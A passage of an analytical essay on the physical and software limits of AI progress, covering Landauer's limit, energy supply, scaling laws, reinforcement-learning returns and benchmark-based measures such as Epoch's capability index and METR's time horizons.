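The estimate for chips rests on Rolf Landauer's 1961 result that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts this minimum at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

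An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

It takes today's figure to be 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Both inputs are questionable, and correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. Real training runs get much less than 10¹³ FLOP from a joule. Llama 3.1 405B's training run used 27 megawatts for 72 days to perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, including cooling and idle time. Starting from that figure, the gap is about 8 orders of magnitude. But ten erasures per operation is very few. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. With 1,000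 erasures per operation, the ceiling falls by two orders of magnitude. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 6 orders of magnitude is still a reasonable central estimate for computers that erase information as they go.

Getting all six orders of magnitude would probably mean replacing the transistor. Forethought, citing Epoch AI, estimates that current chip technology has room for about a 200x improvement, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Each time a gate in a conventional chip switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, treats the energy this takes as a more realistic floor than Landauer's limit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a device can reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes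 in a finite time must use more energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks", which seems the right way to treat the last four orders of magnitude.

Litowitz and colleagues give a far larger figure for AI's inefficiency. They compare the roughly 1.8 joules it takes to generate a token with the minimum energy needed to erase the 12 bits they assign to it. The ratio is 5 × 10¹⁹, or nearly 20 orders of magnitude. About 12 of those come from the roughly 10¹² operations a model performs per token. Better software can reduce that number, though better chips can't, so adding all 20 to a software estimate would count the same improvement twice.

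Reversible computing could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would keep enough information at each step to recover the inputs, then clear its intermediate results by running the steps backwards instead of erasing them. Its theoretical minimum energy per operation is zero, but it would have to switch slowly to waste little energy, and it would need extra circuitry to hold the intermediate results. A developer would therefore need more chips to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing would raise the limit set by energy but make chip production a tighter constraint. Forethought gives no figure for its effect.

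### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It supposed that this share could grow 100-fold, to 10% to 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply it by another billion, adding 9 more orders of magnitude.

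The arithmetic is correct, but "energy captured on Earth" is a more extreme condition than it sounds. The world economy uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much would be about a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet. Even very efficient solar panels would have to cover most of Earth's surface.

Developers have also begun to use up the easier source of growth, a larger share of existing power. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI used 1.6% of American electricity in 2024. If American AI data centres now draw about 14 GW, as estimated above, their share is close to 3%. That share could grow only another tenfold before reaching 30%, so in the United States, which has most of the chips, all but one of the remaining orders of magnitude would have to come from generating more power.

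### Can engineers match the brain?

The brain learns from far less data than current models need, which is why Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls humans a proof of concept. Learning therefore doesn't inherently take trillions of examples, but engineers may not discover how the brain does it. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure covers one person's learning but not the evolution that produced a brain able to learn so well.

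Defenders of the estimate can reply that evolution passed on very little knowledge. The human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. This is a good reply to the claim that people are born with most of their knowledge, but a weaker one to the worry about discovery, because a short set of instructions can still be extremely hard to find.

Models may be able to partly close the gap with humans in sample efficiency without a new algorithm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people can look for the particular information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. Reinforcement learning already gives models some of that feedback. The commenter also notes that people's assumptions about the visual world help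 them on tests meant to measure abstract learning from few examples, so these tests may exaggerate the gap.

Forethought's best argument is that engineers can search deliberately, whereas evolution had no plan. They can develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and keep whatever transfers. Learning methods have often transferred well. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. But Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved, and is unsure whether training from scratch will reach the human level. This uncertainty matters because matching human learning provides five of the 12 orders of magnitude in the limits estimate.

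Estimates of the gains beyond the brain are even more speculative. Critics have asked why better material should be worth at most 300x, rather than 3,000x or 3,000,000x. No physical law sets that cap, and Landauer's limit barely constrains software. Forethought's researchers got several of the ranges by asking knowledgeable people to guess. They argue that this is better than nothing, because it could have turned up no large improvements, and they accept that the true uncertainty is wider than their range.

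Past gains are only a loose check on the limit of 12 orders of magnitude. The August paper notes that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude, for models as good as GPT-2. This is weaker evidence against the limit than it looks, because it measures how efficiently developers can reproduce an old model, while the limit concerns how good a model they can build with a fixed amount of compute. Transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so some technologies do improve this much, but it is unknown whether learning algorithms can.

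Data, possibly the main source of recent software progress, may also get harder to improve. So far, developers have improved it largely by selecting or paying for good human work. Once models surpass the best humans, there will be no better human work to copy. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because models can produce better examples by thinking for longer, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

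### Effective compute after a change of method

Software a trillion times better than today's would probably not be a refined version of it, which makes effective compute a doubtful unit for measuring the improvement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a forecasting framework that is based on effective compute and explicitly assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without discovering a new paradigm.

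Suppose somebody invents a method that gains as much from each doubling of compute as current methods gain from a 1,000-fold increase. Ten doublings, or about three orders of magnitude of compute, would then bring as much improvement as 30 orders of magnitude with current methods. A ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude therefore means something different depending on which method defines the unit. Forethought recognises this problem, and says a major paradigm shift could bring massive progress with little increase in effective compute. The 12 orders of magnitude are best understood as a rough claim that current methods are very far from the best possible, in a unit that would probably stop being meaningful before anyone reached that limit.

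### Why a high ceiling doesn't mean fast progress

Even at a steady pace, reaching the limits could take decades. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as many operations per watt in 2030 as in 2024, which is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the two orders of magnitude available within current chip technology would take 20 years, and all six would take 60. Improving software efficiency by 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years at 3x a year, or 12 years at 10x a year. These rates are likely to fall as the easier improvements run out.

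The August paper models that slowdown with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does the research, progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down once r is below 1. Forethought's median guess is that r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after less than two orders of magnitude of improvement, so progress would be slowing for most of the distance. Forethought says that the assumption of a steady fall could easily be wrong in either direction.

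A fixed supply of chips could also make early progress slower. Forethought's 2026 paper considers the possibility that, without scale-dependent gains, software would improve only half as fast. Halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 would make progress slow down from the beginning, however high the ceiling. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on a related obstacle, which is that dividing a project among more researchers, human or AI, doesn't always speed it up.

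Even a few orders of magnitude more compute can take a long time to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and data centres may limit AI well before fundamental physics does. For illustration, it supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level AI, and that effective physical compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If there were no spare capacity at the start, those two orders of magnitude would take 18 years.

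We also can't infer much from physical limits about what AI could do before reaching them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists limits from thermodynamics, the speed of light and mathematical logic, along with the time that real experiments take. It concludes that it is hard to determine from such limits whether a superintelligent AI could do any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing.

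Forecasters have had more success using the brain to predict when AGI will arrive than to predict the limits of AI. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which looks much better now than it did then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this approach's record as surprisingly good, but no longer uses it to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. It now treats trends in what models can do as better evidence.

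## What does another order of magnitude buy?

To forecast AI's abilities from a count of orders of magnitude, a forecaster has to know how much each one improves them. Researchers can estimate fairly precisely how much each one reduces a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. But hardly anyone cares about loss itself, and the abilities people do care about improve at quite different rates.

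### The scaling law for loss

Researchers usually write the relationship between training compute and loss as

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the compute of a well-designed training run, k is a constant and E, as in the Chinchilla formula, is the error that no model could remove. The other term, the reducible loss, shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponent α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million.

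The 0.05 comes from the Kaplan scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which are now mainly of historical interest. They left out E, so they counted the unpredictable part of text as error that a better model might remove, which makes progress look slower than it is. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the reducible part separately in their 2025 experiments and found larger exponents:

| Fit | Exponent | Cut from 10x compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
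|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 (total loss) | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000x |
| LSTMs, 2025 (reducible loss) | 0.066 | 14% | 40,000x |
| Modern Transformers, 2025 (reducible loss) | 0.092 | 19% | 2,000x |

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes less than five years and a million-fold increase almost nine. But the newer exponents come from training runs far smaller than frontier ones, so the 2,000 figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

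### Is that a poor return?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks these returns are terrible. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), released by Forethought, defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 and would hardly call a problem with a 20th power tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord points out that people should hope for a perceptible improvement when they use 70 times the resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the next halving of the error would take another million-fold increase in compute, and the one after that would probably be "game over".

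Ord's arithmetic is right for the 2020 law. With the newer Transformer exponent, the 20th power becomes an 11th, which is still very steep. He is less convincing when he calls the Chinchilla results even worse because the loss falls more slowly than a power law. Any formula that includes E has this property, since total loss levels off towards E even while the reducible part keeps following a power law. He also argues that better algorithms only lower the compute needed for a given loss and don't change the exponent. That may be true of most of them, but the switch from LSTMs to Transformers did improve the exponent.

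Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. AI companies started with so much room to increase spending that they could afford poor returns, and scaling might eventually produce a system that replaces more than half of human labour. He also accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than any technical measure of quality.

The main reply to Ord, which builds on that last point, is that small falls in loss have accompanied large gains in usefulness. Under the 2020 law, 70 times as much compute cuts the loss by 19%. Yet Epoch AI reports that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the length of task the model could complete half the time grew 36-fold. Ord himself has proposed that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (in human working time). If so, GPT-4's failure rate per minute was 1/36 of GPT-3's, a fall of 97%. That figure is rough, because better methods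 and post-training account for some of the gain, and later work suggests that the failure rate drops as a task goes on. But the gap between 19% and 97% is large enough to show that halving a model's mistakes need not take a million times the compute, even though halving the loss does.

### Loss, benchmark scores and economic value

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with what people want from a model. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post by a practitioner, describes a model as learning common patterns first and rarer ones later. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns celebrity gossip and the style of internet forums long before it learns any serious mathematics. While models were weak, getting better at predicting web pages also made them better at mathematics, because the web contains some mathematics. But at larger scale, further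 improvement in predicting the web does very little for hard mathematics. Developers respond by changing the data to include more examples of the skills they want. However, clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed mixture of data, so a developer who changes the mixture can't use the old curve to predict the result.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that, with the data held fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size or architecture. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task, and ability doesn't always improve as loss falls. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. They trained a neural network to predict these curves from the records of public models. Its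 average error across 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for the usual S-shaped formula.

Other researchers have found more regular trends. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly, without first predicting loss. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed a simple power law, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed the same. This is encouraging for a developer who scales up one recipe, but less useful for comparing frontier models released a year apart, which differ in data, post-training and much else.

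Test scores also can't rise once models answer every question correctly, even if their abilities keep improving. If a test is far too hard, its scores won't show early improvements.

Economic value is even harder to predict from compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum discussion between Ord and his readers, one reader cited two OpenAI charts showing the company's compute and revenue both tripling every year. OpenAI's explanation was that compute produces better models, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute. Ord doubted that tripling compute would keep exactly tripling revenue through every change in technology and competition. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. The charts are weak evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because compute and revenue could grow together for a few years whichever one drives the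 other.

Value may also increase in jumps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, considers a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem. If a $100 query makes no progress on the same problem, spending a thousand times more could be an excellent decision, even though a chart of average scores would show a small gain.

### Redwood Research's conversion

A Redwood Research post tries to express a tenfold increase in effective compute in human terms. It assumes that AIs already match top human professionals. Each further order of magnitude would then give 3 times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) more capable, measured on the spread of ability within a profession.

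In a profession of 2 million people, someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th. Someone two SDs above ranks about 50,000th, three SDs 2,700th and four SDs 63rd, while five SDs is slightly better than the best person in the field. Redwood also gives a simpler version, in which each order of magnitude improves the AI's rank 20-fold, for instance from 2,000th to 100th. It expects this version to be too pessimistic beyond the human range. For example, it thinks the best Go program possible today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

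The figure of 1.2 SDs is a judgment from four comparisons:

| Comparison | What Redwood measured | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Scores on exams with a known human spread | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 | Results in competition mathematics and programming | about 1 |
| Human brains | Correlation between brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing strength over the course of training | 2 to 4 |

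For the exams, Redwood converted each model's percentile to SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 gained 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, from an increase in effective compute of 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The brain comparison is much more speculative. People whose brains are 12% larger (one SD) score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive 12% increases, which would add 6 SDs if the correlation held that far outside the human range and size were the cause. Redwood gives this comparison little weight, but it does raise the final estimate.

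Redwood's median guess is that software would improve by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In its scenario, that year starts with 20,000 copies of the AI working at 50 times human speed. Six orders of magnitude would multiply the number of copies by roughly 1,000 and their speed by 4, giving 20 million copies at 200 times human speed. The improvement would also raise each copy's ability by 7.2 standard deviations, to about 6 standard deviations beyond the best people.

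Redwood's conversion looks somewhat generous. The exam and contest results suggest a gain of about one SD when a developer puts a whole order of magnitude into making a better model. Redwood's figure is slightly higher, and it adds 3.75 times as much work (3 × 1.25). Accepting the conversion requires either the higher returns suggested by brains and Go or software gains that also make models cheaper to run. Redwood calls the post speculative and says the error bars are huge. Still, it is one of the few attempts to say what an order of magnitude means outside benchmarks, and it makes clear that developers can take their gains as quantity, speed or quality.

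### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers can also choose whether to use their compute for pre-training, for reinforcement learning (RL), or for letting the finished model think for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from the last two, using charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The chart for o3 shows roughly the same rate, with 10,000 times as much RL raising the score from 26% to 88%.

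To compare this with pre-training, Ord takes from two earlier studies that 100 times the training compute, about one step in the GPT series, is worth 1,000 times as much thinking. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does, so the exchange rates are:

| Use of compute | Increase worth one GPT step |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100x (2 OOMs) |
| Longer thinking | 1,000x (3 OOMs) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000x (6 OOMs) |

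The last figure is fragile because Ord multiplies several rough ratios to get it. One of the two studies is the Hex study that Aschenbrenner used. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of thinking for each order of magnitude of training, a GPT step would be worth about 250 times as much thinking. The figure for RL would then be about 60,000x, which is still a bad rate but 16 times better than Ord's.

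Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with little detail. It also argues that better methods can change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when RL was a small part of training costs.

The best evidence for this objection is from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time on RL experiments. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

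R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid therefore adds 41% of the total gain, and the next adds only 8%.

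The ceiling depends on the method. Merely using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in the experiments. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so pre-training and RL complement each other. These results make it risky to extend a slope from 2024 over six orders of magnitude, as Ord does. But they also partly support his pessimism, because with a fixed model, method and set of problems, extra compute eventually improves performance by almost nothing.

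Nobody has shown that these curves predict performance at much higher compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 50,000 hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 well, which is a doubling of compute, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits only the middle of the curve, because the experiments were too short to locate the ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds power laws for the best model size and training settings at each level of RL compute. These laws help a developer plan a run, but they don't predict how much the run will improve the model.

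Gains from RL may not carry over to other work, either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other declined. In mathematics, a trained model usually did better on its first attempt, while the original model solved more problems if both had 1,024 attempts. RL had mostly made the model favour strategies that it already used. One exception was a planning task on which the original model rarely succeeded. There, RL raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The value of a tenfold increase in RL therefore depends on the skill, and Ord's figures cover mainly competition mathematics.

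Ord also objects that RL makes each use of a model more expensive, because it helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, thought for about 30 times as long as its predecessor on one test. Epoch AI accepts much of this but expects the extra cost to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5x to 10x a year. For example, a score of about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

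Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that a job twice as long naturally takes an AI about twice as many tokens, just as it would take a person twice the hours. The cost becomes a problem only if it rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, checked this against METR's records. At the edge of each model's ability, successful runs cost about 3% of what a human would, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Ord had found signs of rising hourly costs, but he divided the budget for a model's longest tasks by the length of a typical one, which inflates the hourly rate. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, so 3% is probably too low as an average. The lack of an upward trend is harder to explain this way, and it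 suggests that Ord's worry about cost doesn't apply to most recent progress on these tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning could grow so fast

Poor returns didn't stop RL from producing quick gains, because developers started with so little of it. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and RL begins at 0.01:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
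| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

The first tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* described this catch-up effect in 2025. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that most likely counts only RL, and released it four months after o1. At that pace, RL compute would grow by three orders of magnitude a year, while total training compute was growing 4x a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If RL began at a thousandth of the total, it would catch up in about 15 months (3 ÷ (3 − 0.6) = 1.25 years). After that, its growth would slow to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, because it could grow no faster than the total.

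Developers publish so little about RL that it is hard to say when they reached that point. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 20% as much compute for R1's RL as for pre-training its base model, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. In the October 2025 version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected cheap growth to end after one more tenfold increase, and a month later he allowed for one or two. In February 2026 he predicted a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027, so the main part of his forecast is still untested.

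Once catch-up growth ends, extra RL compute would contribute to progress more slowly, but overall progress might not slow. Epoch AI notes that better data or algorithms may have caused most of the early gains. Developers also gain more from making RL efficient once it takes half of their training budget. Ord expects them to divide compute among pre-training, RL and thinking according to how much doubling each would help. He thinks compute will still matter to progress, but perhaps only half as much as it has since 2020.

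### Reading a count of orders of magnitude

On the current trend, training compute will grow by about 3.5 orders of magnitude by 2030. That figure is enough to estimate the cost of the largest runs and, if the data stay the same, their loss. With the newer Transformer exponent, the reducible part of the loss would fall by about half.

Estimates of the gain in ability vary much more. By Ord's estimates, 3.5 orders of magnitude equal 1.75 GPT steps if they all go into pre-training, but only 0.6 of a step if they all go into RL. Redwood's conversion gives a gain of about 4 standard deviations and 50 times as many copies, but it applies only to AIs that already match top professionals. A forecaster can't use any of these figures to predict which skills will improve or when a model will become reliable enough for a particular job.

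A count of training compute can also miss large gains. For example, o1 outperformed GPT-4o without much more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Effective compute includes such gains, but only because researchers infer them from the new model's scores, so more effective compute brings more capability by definition. A forecaster can use effective compute to make a real prediction only by fixing the conversion between effective compute and capability before seeing the next model's scores.

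## How fast is measured capability rising now?

To set a conversion from compute to capability in advance, forecasters need a measure of capability that doesn't rely on compute. They mostly use Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and METR's estimate of the length of task a model can complete. By both measures, AI has improved much faster since late 2024 than before, and the improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again since late 2025.

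### Many benchmarks on one scale

Because each benchmark becomes too easy for new models within a few years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links old and new benchmarks through models that were tested on both. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's two scores make it possible to compare A with C.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. The expected score is

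score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 98%. The score rises much less between 160 and 170 than between 150 and 160, so a benchmark can separate models only if their abilities are fairly close to its difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

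The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An improvement as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take 17 months at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

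The trend is better established than any single model's score. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 (90% confidence interval 159.0 to 164.9), and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June (159.3 to 165.8). These intervals overlap too much to show which model is better. At the recent rate, a three-point error equals two and a half months of progress, which matters a great deal when comparing two releases but much less when measuring a trend over two years.

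In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. A straight line through the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Some of that gap may come from revisions, since new test results can shift the estimates for older models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI put it at 169.

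A single index also hides differences between fields. When Lee scored the fields separately, Astra got a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Measuring models by the length of task

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. People with the relevant skills carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

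P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A user who needs a success rate of 80% has to give the model shorter tasks. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may take much less time to do them. It still might not be able to replace a programmer for an afternoon, because most jobs are more than a series of self-contained tasks.

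The human times are a weak point because METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact, even when only a few people tried a task or METR had to estimate its length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the recorded times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks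 take an ordinary professional, and horizons would have grown faster than it reports.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through that range mostly in 2023 and 2024. Their horizons grew faster than their abilities in those years, so the speed-up since then is probably larger than the doubling times imply.

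### Doubling times in orders of magnitude

METR estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The chart that it replaced in November 2026 had a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update that month, put it at about 3.6 months. A doubling time of d months gives 12/d doublings a year, or 0.30 × 12/d orders of magnitude:

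| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 8x | 0.9 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.0 |

The horizons themselves are roughly consistent with the fast rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR changed its tasks in between, so this is only a rough check.

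These are orders of magnitude of human working time, so they should not be added to orders of magnitude of compute. The two are easy to confuse because Aschenbrenner's count also grows by one order of magnitude a year. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, while the horizon was doubling every seven months, then each order of magnitude of effective compute brought 0.44 orders of magnitude of horizon. From the doubling time alone, we can't tell whether the horizon is growing faster today because effective compute is growing by 2.3 orders of magnitude a year, or because effective compute is still growing by 1.2 and each order of magnitude now brings 0.85 orders of magnitude of horizon.

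### Testing for acceleration

Progress might have sped up once to a new steady rate, or it might still be accelerating. These possibilities look similar over a year but lead to very different five-year forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

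The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can always fit the past, so they judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early AI models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model and repeated the test.

For the ECI, the horizon and mathematics, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the most accurate forecast. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. The data up to April 2026 are therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but we can't tell from them whether it was still speeding up.

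WeirdML V2 results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models on this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of problem. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result fits with the other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

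*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in equal periods grows steadily on a logarithmic chart and accelerates on an ordinary one. Lewis is right that we can't determine by experiment which chart to use. But a poor choice of scale would not easily explain why the trends in three measures all bent at about the time developers adopted a new way of training.

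### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

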